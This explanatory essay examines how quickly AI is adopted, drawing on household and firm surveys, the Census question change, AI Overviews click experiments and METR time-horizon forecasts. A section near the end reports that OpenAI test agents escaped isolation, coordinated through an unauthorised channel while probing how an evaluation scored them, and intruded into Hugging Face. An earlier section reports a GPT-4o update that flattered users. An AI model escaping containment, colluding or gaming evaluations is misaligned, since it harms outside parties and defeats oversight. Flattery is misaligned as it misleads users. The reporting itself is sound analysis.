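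The case shows that a technology can work well for decades before it brings much benefit. It is a weaker guide to how long AI will take, since an office can change its approval procedure without altering its building. Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on the examples of computers and the internet, which by their account went through the same cycle of building and adoption over several decades.

### The dispute over speed

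*After the ChatGPT Moment* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, uses historical data on how quickly American households adopted technologies from electricity to microwave ovens. Electricity took around four decades to reach 70% of households, and the telephone took about six. Later technologies spread faster, and the fitted time to reach 70% fell from around 40 years in 1900 to about 17 years in 2000.

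Extending the trend to 2022, when ChatGPT was released, gives a prediction of about eight years to reach 10% of households and ten and a half to reach 30%. Epoch AI estimates that 10% of Americans used ChatGPT weekly within just under two years, and 30% about six months later. This compares individuals with households, and free software with appliances that people had to buy, but an error of a few years in either figure would not close the gap.

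Narayanan and Kapoor mostly dispute what adoption figures count. One study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers reached only 20% in three years. The comparison is uneven because computers were expensive and a chatbot account is free. The same study estimated that workers used AI for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

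Accounting for how much people use a technology can reverse the ranking. If 40% of adults use a chatbot for one hour a week and 20% use a computer for ten, the chatbot has twice as many users, but computer use averages two hours per adult, five times the chatbot's 0.4. These hours are invented, and Narayanan and Kapoor claim only that AI adoption may have been slower than computer adoption, depending on the measure.

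Their argument is weaker on the well-known chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months. They rightly object that it compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until one's friends join, and with Spotify, which was invitation-only at first. They also imply that growth slowed once curious people had tried ChatGPT, since its user count had apparently only doubled to 200 million a year later. Epoch AI's figures show a rise from 110 million users in January 2024 to 500 million in April 2025. The counts may use different definitions, but growth had clearly not stopped.

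Use per person seems to have grown as well. In October 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the number of tokens across its systems had risen fifty-fold in about a year. The number of ChatGPT users had grown by a factor of 2.5 to 3, so Epoch AI infers that tokens per user rose by up to twenty-fold, though it warns that longer replies could explain some of the increase.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after OpenAI first released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on a given day. OpenAI then released GPT-5, which chose the model automatically, and use of the reasoning models rose dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the episode as an example of a company learning to build better products. It also shows that slow adoption can look like a matter of habit when the cause is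 an awkward menu, which the provider can remove for everybody at once.

### AI that does the integration itself

Another objection to using past technologies as a guide is that the slow human part of diffusion might speed up as AI becomes more capable. An electric motor could not redesign the factory, but a sufficiently capable AI system might read a firm's records, interview its staff, write software to connect its systems and propose a new way of working.

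There is some evidence that AI upgrades can spread faster than upgrades to older technologies. Epoch AI found that customers who paid for Anthropic's models through its API moved almost all their use to the newest model within two months, because it plugs into the software they already have. A factory owner could not upgrade every motor in two months. Still, a firm that swaps one model for a better one has not changed how it divides up its work.

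Investors may also find a way round reluctant organisations. Some plan to buy ordinary businesses, such as dental or accounting practices, and rebuild them around AI. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that these plans may be hype (*Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, AI as Normal Technology newsletter, June 2026).

Their main answer is that the limits lie outside the AI system, so a better system cannot remove them. Narayanan gives the example of new medicines, which often need trials on thousands of people over 10 to 15 years. This argument is persuasive for medicine and other fields where knowledge comes from watching people over time, but less so for office work, where the limits are mostly rules and customs that a competitor might drop.

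For office work they rely on an analysis of software engineering. They divide the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that somebody answers for. AI speeds up the writing, which Narayanan puts at perhaps a third of the work. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the consequence:

S = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

If coding makes up a third of a job and becomes 8 times as fast while the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes about 1.4 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the job would go only 1.5 times as fast.

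The essay in AI as Normal Technology cites a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AI agents led them to write eight times as many lines but publish only 30% more releases. That is roughly what the formula predicts, though writing eight times as much code is not the same as coding eight times as fast. The estimate that developers spend one third of their time coding is also uncertain. Earlier studies found anywhere from 9% to 61%, which would cap the overall speedup at between 1.1 and about 2.6 times.

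The formula assumes that s is fixed. If agents learn to choose what to build and to check the result, s rises and so does the ceiling. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that once AI can make a decision, that decision no longer gives a firm an advantage over its rivals, so people move on to harder decisions. They add that societies can choose, through law and professional norms, to keep people accountable for what AI produces. But including that choice makes the theory, which they describe as a prescription as well as a prediction, harder to test. If governments relaxed the rules and diffusion then sped up, the forecast would be wrong, but the account of what slows diffusion might still be right.

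Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) also limit the scope of their thesis. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they accept that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. The limits on the speed of adoption protect jobs better than they protect computer networks, and Kapoor and Narayanan base their case on misuse on separate arguments about defence and resilience. They repeat their exception for recursive self-improvement in their reply to Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the rival forecast *AI 2027*. They expect that if their thesis is wrong, all of it will be wrong.

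### What would count against decades

New benchmark records would not refute the claim that adoption takes longer than invention, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to rise quickly. For the same reason, they found it strange that GPT-5's disappointing reception won them readers. Layoffs are also poor evidence against the claim, because firms have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. In one survey, 59% of American hiring managers said they emphasized AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because that explanation was better received than financial trouble.

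If a profession reorganised itself around AI within a few years, that would seriously challenge the view that adoption takes longer than invention. Firms in that profession would let agents handle whole cases unattended, organise their remaining staff differently and produce far more as a result. Software engineering is the natural place to look first, since programmers adopted AI quickly and face few regulatory barriers.

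The figures for 2026 do not come close to this. Software releases have risen much less than the amount of code written. New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a cause, and by late May only one had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 affected workers. The box relies on employers' honesty, but the same employers credited AI in public. In a study by Federal Reserve economists, the number of software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. If that gap lasted ten years, the profession would be about a quarter smaller than it would otherwise have been, though no single year's figures would show so large a change.

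Tests of agents on open-ended work support the same conclusion. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents had produced, and they plan to repeat the exercise with newer models. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a post by a scholar of technology on the blog How to Think About Technology, calls the adoption of generative AI so far "totally normal, and boring even", with most people waiting until early adopters show them it is useful.

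The early part of an S-curve does not show how long the rest will take, so none of this confirms that diffusion will take decades. Agent reliability may provide an earlier test. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that if the trend they measured continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable within three years, or by early 2029. They expect progress to slow, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

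## What adoption surveys show and what they miss

The figures on software engineers and layoffs cover one profession and one state. For the economy as a whole, the evidence on how fast AI is spreading comes mostly from surveys, which seem to contradict each other. The Economic Innovation Group collected estimates of the share of American businesses using AI in 2025, which ranged from 9% to 78%. Most of this spread arises because the survey teams question different people, count different things as AI and weight the answers differently. A change of method can also produce a sudden jump in a survey's results when adoption itself has not jumped.

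### Firms, workers and payrolls

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board staff note, compares three of the better surveys. The largest is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It samples about 1.2 million businesses with employees, divided into six panels, and contacts one panel of about 200,000 every two weeks. Around 20,000 firms answered each round in late 2025. Each firm counts once, regardless of size.

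The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey workers instead. Four times a year, their Real-Time Population Survey asks 5,000 to 6,000 people whether they use generative AI (AI that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts) for their job. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked 1,032 senior executives which of seven technologies their firms used. The list included robotics and autonomous vehicles as well as large language models. The Atlanta Fed weights each answer by the firm's number of employees, so its result approximates the share of the workforce at firms that use AI.

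| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Share of what | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Someone at the firm | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | Firms | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers | Generative AI for one's own job | Workers | 41% |
| Atlanta Fed | Executives | Large language models that generate text | Employment | 54% |
| Atlanta Fed | Executives | Any of seven technologies | Employment | 78% |

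All these figures could be accurate at the same time. An economy of 100 firms might have 90 with 10 employees each and ten with 310 each, for a total of 4,000 workers. If all ten large firms and eight of the small ones use AI, then 18% of firms use it, but those firms employ 3,180 people, or about 80% of the workforce. If half of those people use AI themselves, about 40% of workers do.

According to Allen, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms and provide 27% of jobs, while those with 250 or more make up 0.9% and provide 56%. Large firms are the heaviest adopters of AI, so any survey that gives them more weight will show more adoption.

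Weighting closes only part of the gap, however. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Census Bureau researchers weighted their survey answers by employment, which raised their figure from 18% to 32%, still 46 points below the Atlanta Fed's 78%. Up to 24 of those points could come from the Atlanta Fed's wider list of technologies, since its figure for large language models alone is 54%. The remaining 22 points are harder to explain.

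The two surveys may reach different kinds of firm. In a Richmond Fed interview, *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026), John Haltiwanger, a co-author of the Census study, said that larger firms in AI-intensive sectors such as information and professional services had adoption rates of 50% to 70%. He added that when his team matched the mix of firm sizes and industries in the Atlanta Fed's survey and in a survey of finance chiefs, it got very similar numbers. This is good evidence that the surveys agree about similar firms, and it suggests that the 78% describes those firms better than it does the whole workforce. Allen recommends treating the figure as an upper bound on access to AI tools at work.

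The results may also depend on who answers the survey. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) uses the Atlanta Fed's answers together with similar surveys in Britain, Germany and Australia. It argues that executives are best placed to know what their firms use. But Allen notes that executives may also feel pressure to report AI as a sign of efficiency. In the Census survey, 10% to 11% of respondents said they did not know.

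Some of those who did answer were probably wrong. In the Census study, firms where at least some workers used generative AI accounted for 41% of employment. The Real-Time Population Survey found that 41% of workers used it. Both figures can be right only if nearly everybody at those firms uses AI, which is unlikely. The surveys cover slightly different people, since the Census sample omits farms and the self-employed, but the most likely explanation is that many of the people who answered for their firms don't know about their colleagues' informal use.

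### When the question changed

Until autumn 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025, to about 10%. In November, the bureau began asking about a business's use of AI "in any of its business functions", and about 17% answered yes.

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier pace. The seven-point step equals about 1.8 years at 3.9 points a year, or about 1.6 years after subtracting the roughly two months between the readings. That is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but it looks like a sudden jump on a chart of three years of data. Almost none of the step was real, since two months at the earlier pace would have added less than one point.

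The size of the November step also depends on the trend it is compared with. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fitted two straight lines to the answers under the old wording and found that growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around August 2024. Poleg let the data choose the date of the bend and calls the result exploratory. If the bend is real, it is more interesting than the November step, because the question stayed the same throughout. At the earlier rate, the step would equal almost six years of growth.

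The Census Bureau's interviews with respondents show why its old question undercounted AI use. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the bureau's explanation that some respondents did not think of their business as producing goods or services. Others answered no, then later in the interview described using AI for hiring, accounting or project management. Ramp sells expense-management software and publishes a rival index, and its economist had campaigned for the change to the question, but the quoted passages come from the bureau.

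The new wording affected some industries more than others. In manufacturing, reported use rose by 7.5 percentage points, to more than two and a half times its earlier level. In professional services, such as law and consulting, it rose by 10.6 points, an increase of less than 50 percent. A manufacturer can easily separate making goods from office work. For a law firm, writing documents is both office work and part of the service it sells, so more law firms had probably answered yes under the old wording.

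The old Census question misled researchers studying how AI spreads. For about two years, worker surveys put AI use at 35% to 40% while the Census figure was 5% to 7%, and several early papers concluded that firms were lagging far behind their employees. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), by a team that includes Bick, Blandin and Deming, calls that gap mostly illusory.

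Improving the question also had a drawback. A Census economist who opposed the change told Ramp that the bureau would lose the ability to track growth from 2023 onwards. In September 2025, shortly before the switch, the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". It used the Census series, in which the rate for firms with 250 or more employees had slipped from about 14% in July to 12% in August. It is now hard to say whether that was a pause or noise, because the bureau stopped asking the question a few weeks later.

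*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) redraws the chart from the bureau's release of 22 October 2026, averaging six successive surveys and separating the two question wordings. Under the new wording, the adoption rate for the largest firms rose from about 30% in early 2026 to 40.7%. The rate was 33.5% for firms with 100 to 249 employees, 27.9% for those with 50 to 99, and between 21% and 24% for each of the four groups of smaller firms. Nearly all firms are small, so the overall rate must have been about 23%.

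That is close to what firms had predicted. In the Census supplement, a set of extra questions asked from November 2025 to February 2026, adoption was 18% and firms expected it to reach 22% within six months. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* summarises a Census release in which the national rate reached 19.8% in early May, with gains among firms of 20 or more employees and no significant change among smaller ones. By October, adoption had also risen among the smallest firms.

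The series may be about to break again because the bureau changed its question on 19 October 2026, following an executive order. It now asks whether a business uses "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called artificial intelligence. The new form also has a longer list of examples, including forecasting, pricing and quality control. Some respondents might say no because superintelligence sounds like something their firm does not have, while others might say yes because the examples remind them of a use they had forgotten. If the rate moves, the total will not show which of these effects caused it, or whether adoption changed.

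### How much of the work

A yes-or-no question about AI use doesn't distinguish a firm that uses AI for one task from a firm that has rebuilt itself around AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's supplement therefore measured the number of business functions, such as customer service, human resources and legal compliance, in which a firm uses AI. Among adopters, 57% used AI in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). Workers' use was similarly narrow. In 65% of the firms where workers used generative AI, they used it for three or fewer kinds of task, and writing or editing was by far the most common.

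These answers came from the roughly 10% of firms that replied, about 117,000 over the whole supplement. A sample that large keeps chance error small, but it does not correct the bias that would result if firms interested in AI were more or less likely to reply than others.

Breadth does not measure intensity of use. For that, the best American series is the Real-Time Population Survey's question about frequency.

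| Use of generative AI at work, share of workers | November 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any use | 31.0% | 40.7% |
| At least once in the last week | 26.3% | 35.2% |
| Every day in the last week | 9.1% | 12.0% |

The figures in all three rows grew by about a third. About 29% of users used generative AI daily in both 2024 and 2025. By this measure, more people were using AI, but the typical user was not using it more often.

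Frequency is a crude measure, though, because somebody who asks a chatbot to polish one e-mail each morning counts as a daily user, and so does a programmer whose AI agents write code all day. Asking about hours is a little better. In the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than two thirds of executives used AI regularly, but the average was 1.5 hours a week, which is under 4% of a 40-hour week. Executives spend much of their time in meetings, so their hours may be a poor guide to how much their staff use AI.

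Other surveys report different levels of daily use. Gallup found that 8% of workers used AI daily in mid-2025. In a December 2025 survey by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues, 33% of the workers who used generative AI did so daily.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, a monitor last updated on 18 November 2026, brings together several of these surveys. It reports that 62% of Americans used generative AI at work or in their personal lives in May 2026. Nearly 90% of users used it every week, but only about a quarter used it every day, or roughly 15% of the population. The surveys no longer show the same trend for use at work. Gallup's survey and the Real-Time Population Survey show a continued rise towards 50%, while the survey by Hartley and colleagues shows a fall.

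Executives expect few more firms to start using AI. The Stanford monitor draws on surveys of senior executives in seven countries, conducted between May and July 2026. In those surveys, a net 4% of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some in the next three years. Executives in most of the countries even expected generative AI adoption to fall. The forecast could mean that the S-curve is levelling off. It could also mean that a yes-or-no question measures little once most large firms have said yes, and that any later growth will be in how much work they hand over to AI.

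Estimates for the general population vary just as widely. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market introduction, based on the Real-Time Population Survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. It also cites Microsoft's estimate that 28.3% of Americans used AI in the second half of 2025, and a McKinsey survey in which 88% of respondents said their organisations used AI. Comparing any of these figures with the Census Bureau's 18% requires first checking who is in each sample.

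### The AI that nobody reports

All of these surveys rely on respondents recognising AI, and people often miss it when it is built into everyday products, as Gallup found with weather apps and voice assistants.

Suppose a dental practice's booking software starts to predict which patients will miss their appointments, and the office manager sees a coloured dot beside some names. She doesn't know this is AI, so she answers no to the Census question about AI, as she would have under the old wording, although she now uses the predictions to decide whom to phone every afternoon. Surveying the rest of the staff would not help, because they don't know either. The Stanford monitor similarly warns that its figures may leave out built-in tools such as spell checking and autocomplete.

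Naming specific products seems to help surveys detect the use of AI built into other software. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* describes a Goldman Sachs report on small-business owners who had completed the bank's training programme. Of those who used AI, 54% said they used AI features in existing software such as QuickBooks or Microsoft 365, and 86% said they used chatbots. These owners are not typical, since about 86% of the programme's graduates used AI in 2026, nearly four times the Census rate for firms. The 54% also includes only features the owners had noticed.

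Eurostat coordinates a survey of firms with at least ten employees in 32 countries. It prompts respondents differently, by asking about eight named technologies, including speech recognition, image recognition and natural language generation. A firm counts as an adopter if it uses any of them for any business purpose. Someone who thinks of AI as a chatbot may still tick the box for speech recognition because the firm's telephone system transcribes calls.

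The uses of AI that European firms report explain much of what the old American question missed. Among EU firms that use AI, about 21% use it in production processes, compared with 35% in marketing and sales and 31% in organising business processes. Across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose averages five times the share using it in production. In early 2025, 7% of American firms reported using AI in production. The St. Louis Fed applied the European relationship to that figure and projected that 34% would have reported some use if asked questions like Eurostat's.

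When the Census Bureau did broaden its question, it got 17%, half of the projected figure. The St. Louis Fed's economists attribute the difference mainly to format. The bureau asks one general question with a few examples, whereas Eurostat goes through a list. They note that the Census supplements, which had longer lists, also found higher rates. Leaving out firms with fewer than ten employees, as Eurostat does, makes little difference.

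The 34% projection may be too high, though. By October 2025, the American production rate had reached 10%, for which the same method predicts that 45% of firms use AI for any purpose. Broadening the question multiplied the American rate by only 1.7. A European firm that uses AI for advertising can tick "marketing" and leave "production processes" blank. The old American survey had only one box, and some firms may have ticked it for advertising as well. If so, the old American figure already included uses that Eurostat would have counted under other categories, and the projection is an overestimate.

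Listing technologies in a survey only helps it count AI that somebody at the firm knows about. The dental practice would probably also answer no to Eurostat, unless the supplier's brochure had mentioned machine learning.

Payment records don't depend on respondents recognizing that they use AI, but they can miss AI that businesses get without paying extra. Ramp, an expense-management company, counts a business as an adopter when its accounts show spending on AI products. By that measure, 46.6% of its customers were using AI in December 2025. Only 4.3% were paying Google for AI, but Ramp warns that it is probably undercounting businesses that get Gemini, Google's model, at no extra charge with their office subscription. The Economic Innovation Group points out that Ramp's customers are also a poor sample of American business. Ramp's index jumped by 13 points in a few months in early 2025,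 while growth in the Census series slowed in the second quarter.

No survey or payment index accurately measures how much embedded use there is. Adding the missing users would raise any adoption curve, but it is harder to say how it would affect the curve's shape.

### Which layers look gradual

These surveys measure adoption, not capability or public release, so they are no evidence about whether AI systems improve smoothly. They do give fairly strong evidence that adoption has been gradual for the AI that people know they are using. Within each wording of the Census question, the rate for firms has risen a few percentage points a year. The share of workers using generative AI has risen quickly, by about ten points a year, but without a sudden jump. Firms' own forecasts have been about right, both in the first half of 2025 and in 2026, which would be surprising if adoption came in sudden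 jumps.

However, the survey methods smooth the data. An average of six fortnightly surveys spreads any overnight change over about three months, so a jump of six points would appear as six steps of one point. The Real-Time Population Survey has only one reading a quarter. These surveys could not show whether a change took a weekend or a season.

Smoothing is a bigger problem for embedded AI. If the supplier of the dental software turned on its prediction feature for 5,000 practices on a single night, use would jump that night. The surveys would show nothing at first, then a slow rise as office managers came across the feature, read about it or saw a new line on the invoice. The Census change of wording had the opposite effect, producing a jump on the chart when use in the economy had not jumped.

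The evidence on how intensively people use AI is thinner and mixed. The steady proportion of daily users suggests gradual change, but the rapid growth in tokens per user at OpenAI suggests that some people were giving AI much more work. A survey that records only whether someone used AI on a given day would miss a sudden move from asking questions to running agents.

Effects on daily life are the hardest to put a date on. Nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years, and only 2% of firms in the Census supplement said they had cut jobs because of it. Both results fit a slow start. But Haltiwanger told the Richmond Fed that the few firms reporting job losses were those making large organisational changes. He was cautious about how long the national figure would stay low. The supplement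 closed in February 2026, and the regular Census question does not ask about jobs.

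## How sudden changes happen during gradual adoption

The share of people who use AI can rise by only a few points a year while a single event changes what millions of them see or can rely on within days. A company may switch on a feature for all its customers or change the model behind a product. A fault at one provider may stop every service that depends on it, and a system may do damage before its developer has released it. None of these requires users to decide anything. Some people also argue that steady progress alone can cause a sudden change, when a system that used to fail too often becomes reliable enough to use.

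### A feature that arrives for everyone

On 14 May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, which are model-written summaries that often appear above the links, to all its search users in the United States. Until then, people had seen them by joining an experiment called Search Labs. Reid (2024), in *Generative AI in Search*, announced for Google that hundreds of millions of people would have access that week and that the company expected to reach more than a billion by the end of the year. By Epoch AI's estimate, ChatGPT had taken almost two years to reach 10% of Americans.

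These people had access to AI in their searches, but few had decided to use it. Their behaviour still seems to have changed. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults who let the Pew Research Center record it throughout March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI overview. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They were also more likely to stop browsing altogether after seeing a page with an overview (26% against 16%), and they clicked on a source cited in the overview only about 1% of the time.

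Those differences could come from the searches themselves. Google shows overviews more often for long queries and for questions, and people who ask simple questions may not need to visit a website. Chapekis and colleagues still found fewer clicks after adjusting for the length and wording of queries, but they say their data cannot establish cause. They collected the results pages in April, up to six weeks after the searches, so some pages may have differed from the ones people saw.

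The experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) deals with both problems. For two weeks, 1,065 Americans used a browser extension. One randomly chosen group saw Google as usual. For another, the extension deleted each overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. On searches that triggered an overview, people who could see it clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people who could not. On searches that triggered none, the two groups behaved alike, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. In a later analysis, Agarwal and Sen put the loss of clicks at 39.8%.

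Google showed overviews on about 42% of the queries in the experiment. If each of those lost 0.23 clicks, websites lost roughly one visit for every ten searches, with or without an overview. The participants all used Chrome on a desktop computer and had signed up to a paid survey site, so the loss on phones could be larger or smaller. Hiding the overviews made no difference to how easily people said they found information.

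Reid had written that links inside overviews get more clicks than the same pages would get as ordinary results. That could be true even if total clicks fall, because cited pages may gain fewer clicks than other pages lose. In the experiment, cited links accounted for only about 8% of clicks.

Google has kept AI Overviews, which by its own count more than 2.5 billion people use each month (Pichai, 2026, *I/O 2026*). The rise in the share of searches showing an overview, from 18% in one study to 42% in the other, is not a measured trend because the studies used different samples. But Google decides how often overviews appear, so it can make people use AI more intensively without anyone choosing to use it more.

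### An update that changes every conversation

Once people rely on a product, its maker can also change how it behaves. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used by default, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

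OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause. During one stage of training, the model writes replies, reward signals rate them, and the training makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tried it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings probably made the flattery worse because people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them.

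In OpenAI's tests before the launch, the updated model did well on prepared questions, and a small group of users liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead. A larger user trial would probably not have helped, because the trial measured whether people liked the replies, and the problem was that the replies were designed too much to please them.

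By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and this quickly reduced the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

OpenAI had expected a subtle change and had not announced it. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the previous year, so people who thought they were using the same product were using several slightly different ones. This comes from the company's own account, which does not estimate how many people the flattery harmed. The account is still unusually detailed evidence that a harmful change can pass every numerical test and reach hundreds of millions of people in a day.

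### One fault in many services

A provider can change everybody's service by accident, too, as Amazon did in the October 2025 outage that disrupted Snapchat, Signal and Lloyds together.

In its published account, Amazon traced the failure to a blank entry in an address list. Programs find one another by looking up addresses, and an automatic system kept the address of a widely used Amazon database up to date. Two copies of that system, one running late, worked on the entry at the same time and together erased it. The database still worked, but other programs couldn't find it. Engineers restored the address in under three hours. But by then, the system that rents out Amazon's computers had lost track of many of them, because it kept its records in that database. It had more records to renew than it could handle, and customers had problems for about 14 hours in all.

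No AI model failed that day, but AI services run on the same kind of infrastructure and can also fail in ways of their own. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 severe incidents in cloud services that run language models into four groups: infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operational failures. It does not count how many businesses stopped work at the same time.

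Statisticians call failures that tend to happen together correlated. Suppose that n services each fail on a share p of days, and that the correlation between any two of them is ρ, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. On average np services fail each day, whatever ρ is. The variance, which measures how far the daily number strays from that average, does depend on ρ:

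variance = np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the 1,000 insurers that each have one bad day in a hundred fail independently, the standard deviation of the number of failures per day is about 3, so a day with 20 failures, twice the average, would be very unusual. If they all rent the same model and fail only when it does, the standard deviation is almost 100. Even a correlation of 0.1, which might reflect one shared component among many separate ones, gives a standard deviation of about 32, ten times the figure for independent failures.

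As adoption gradually grows, the same fault can do more harm. The invented product whose S-curve has a ceiling of 80% was used by 3.8% of adults in year 3 and 58.5% in year 7. If one provider served all of them, the same outage would interrupt about 15 times as many people in year 7. It would probably also do more damage to each of them. In year 3 a firm could go back to its old procedure for a day, but by year 7 the people who knew that procedure might have left.

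### Harm before release

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers to download. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had meant to keep them isolated. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, and it moved to contain them.

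METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published an independent investigation in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed to be separate had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought these agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them, not to steal the answers.

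The harm bypassed the layers of release and adoption. Hugging Face had not bought these agents or agreed to the test, and a survey of AI use on 10 July would have shown no sign of the danger. Staged release, in which a developer gives access to a few users before the rest, would not have helped, because it begins after this kind of testing. The case resembles the exception that Kapoor and Narayanan make for attackers, but it involved no human attacker, only a company trying to measure a risk.

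Detection also differed from the GPT-4o case. Millions of people were reading the flattering replies, and OpenAI decided to act within three days. Nobody outside OpenAI was using the test agents, and a week passed between the end of the intrusion and the finding that OpenAI's agents were behind it. Still, daily life didn't change for most people. The incident shows that serious harm can come first, not that it usually will.

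### When does steady progress become useful?

METR's measurements make it possible to estimate how quickly an AI system might cross the threshold of usefulness that the Noahpinion essay described.

METR gives AI agents tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people on most of the same tasks. It fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from how long a task takes a person. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which that chance is 80%. On METR's old set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

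A task that takes a person 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, will therefore reach 80% success when the 80% horizon has grown from 27 minutes to 289. That is growth by a factor of 10.7. If d is the number of months the horizons take to double, the wait is

wait = d × log₂(289 / 27) = d × 3.4

Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that the horizon was doubling roughly every four months. At that pace (d = 4), the wait is about 14 months. The calculation assumes that the pace continues, that the 80% horizon stays the same fraction of the 50% horizon, and that success on METR's tasks carries over to real tasks.

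METR's curve also gives the steps in between. Its formula, as METR (2026) sets it out, is

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon, p is the success rate and β is the steepness of the curve. The two figures for Claude Opus 4.5 imply a β of about 0.58. Each doubling of h then multiplies the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, by about 1.5.

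| Months from the start | 50% horizon | Chance of success on the 4 h 49 min task |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | 36 minutes | 23% |
| 0 | 4 h 49 min | 50% |
| 4 | 9 h 38 min | 60% |
| 8 | 19 hours | 69% |
| 12 | 39 hours | 77% |
| 24 | 308 hours | 92% |
| 36 | 2,466 hours | 97% |

The last column has no jump, but a firm may still experience one, depending on what failure costs it. Let v be what the firm saves when the agent succeeds and c what it loses when the agent fails. Handing over the task is worthwhile once p × v is greater than (1 − p) × c, or equivalently once the odds of success, p/(1 − p), exceed c/v. If a failure costs four times what a success saves, the firm should wait until the agent succeeds more than 80% of the time. When the agent passes that mark, the right decision changes from keeping the task to handing it over, although the agent has barely improved since the month before.

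An agent becomes worth using at different times for different firms, depending on what its failures cost them. This takes about 7 months where a failure costs twice what a success saves, and about 39 months where it costs 50 times what a success saves. If costs vary that much across an economy, steady progress leads firms to adopt agents over several years, much as in an ordinary adoption curve. A sudden change requires many users to have the same threshold, or one supplier to decide for all of them. For example, an accounting software company that judged an agent good enough in March could switch it on for every customer in April.

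### How far to trust the 14 months

The result is sensitive to each input. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, which would lengthen the wait to two years. It also found that 80% horizons were roughly 5 times shorter than 50% horizons, compared with nearly 11 times shorter for Claude Opus 4.5. With a ratio of 5 and a doubling time of four months, the wait falls to about 9 months.

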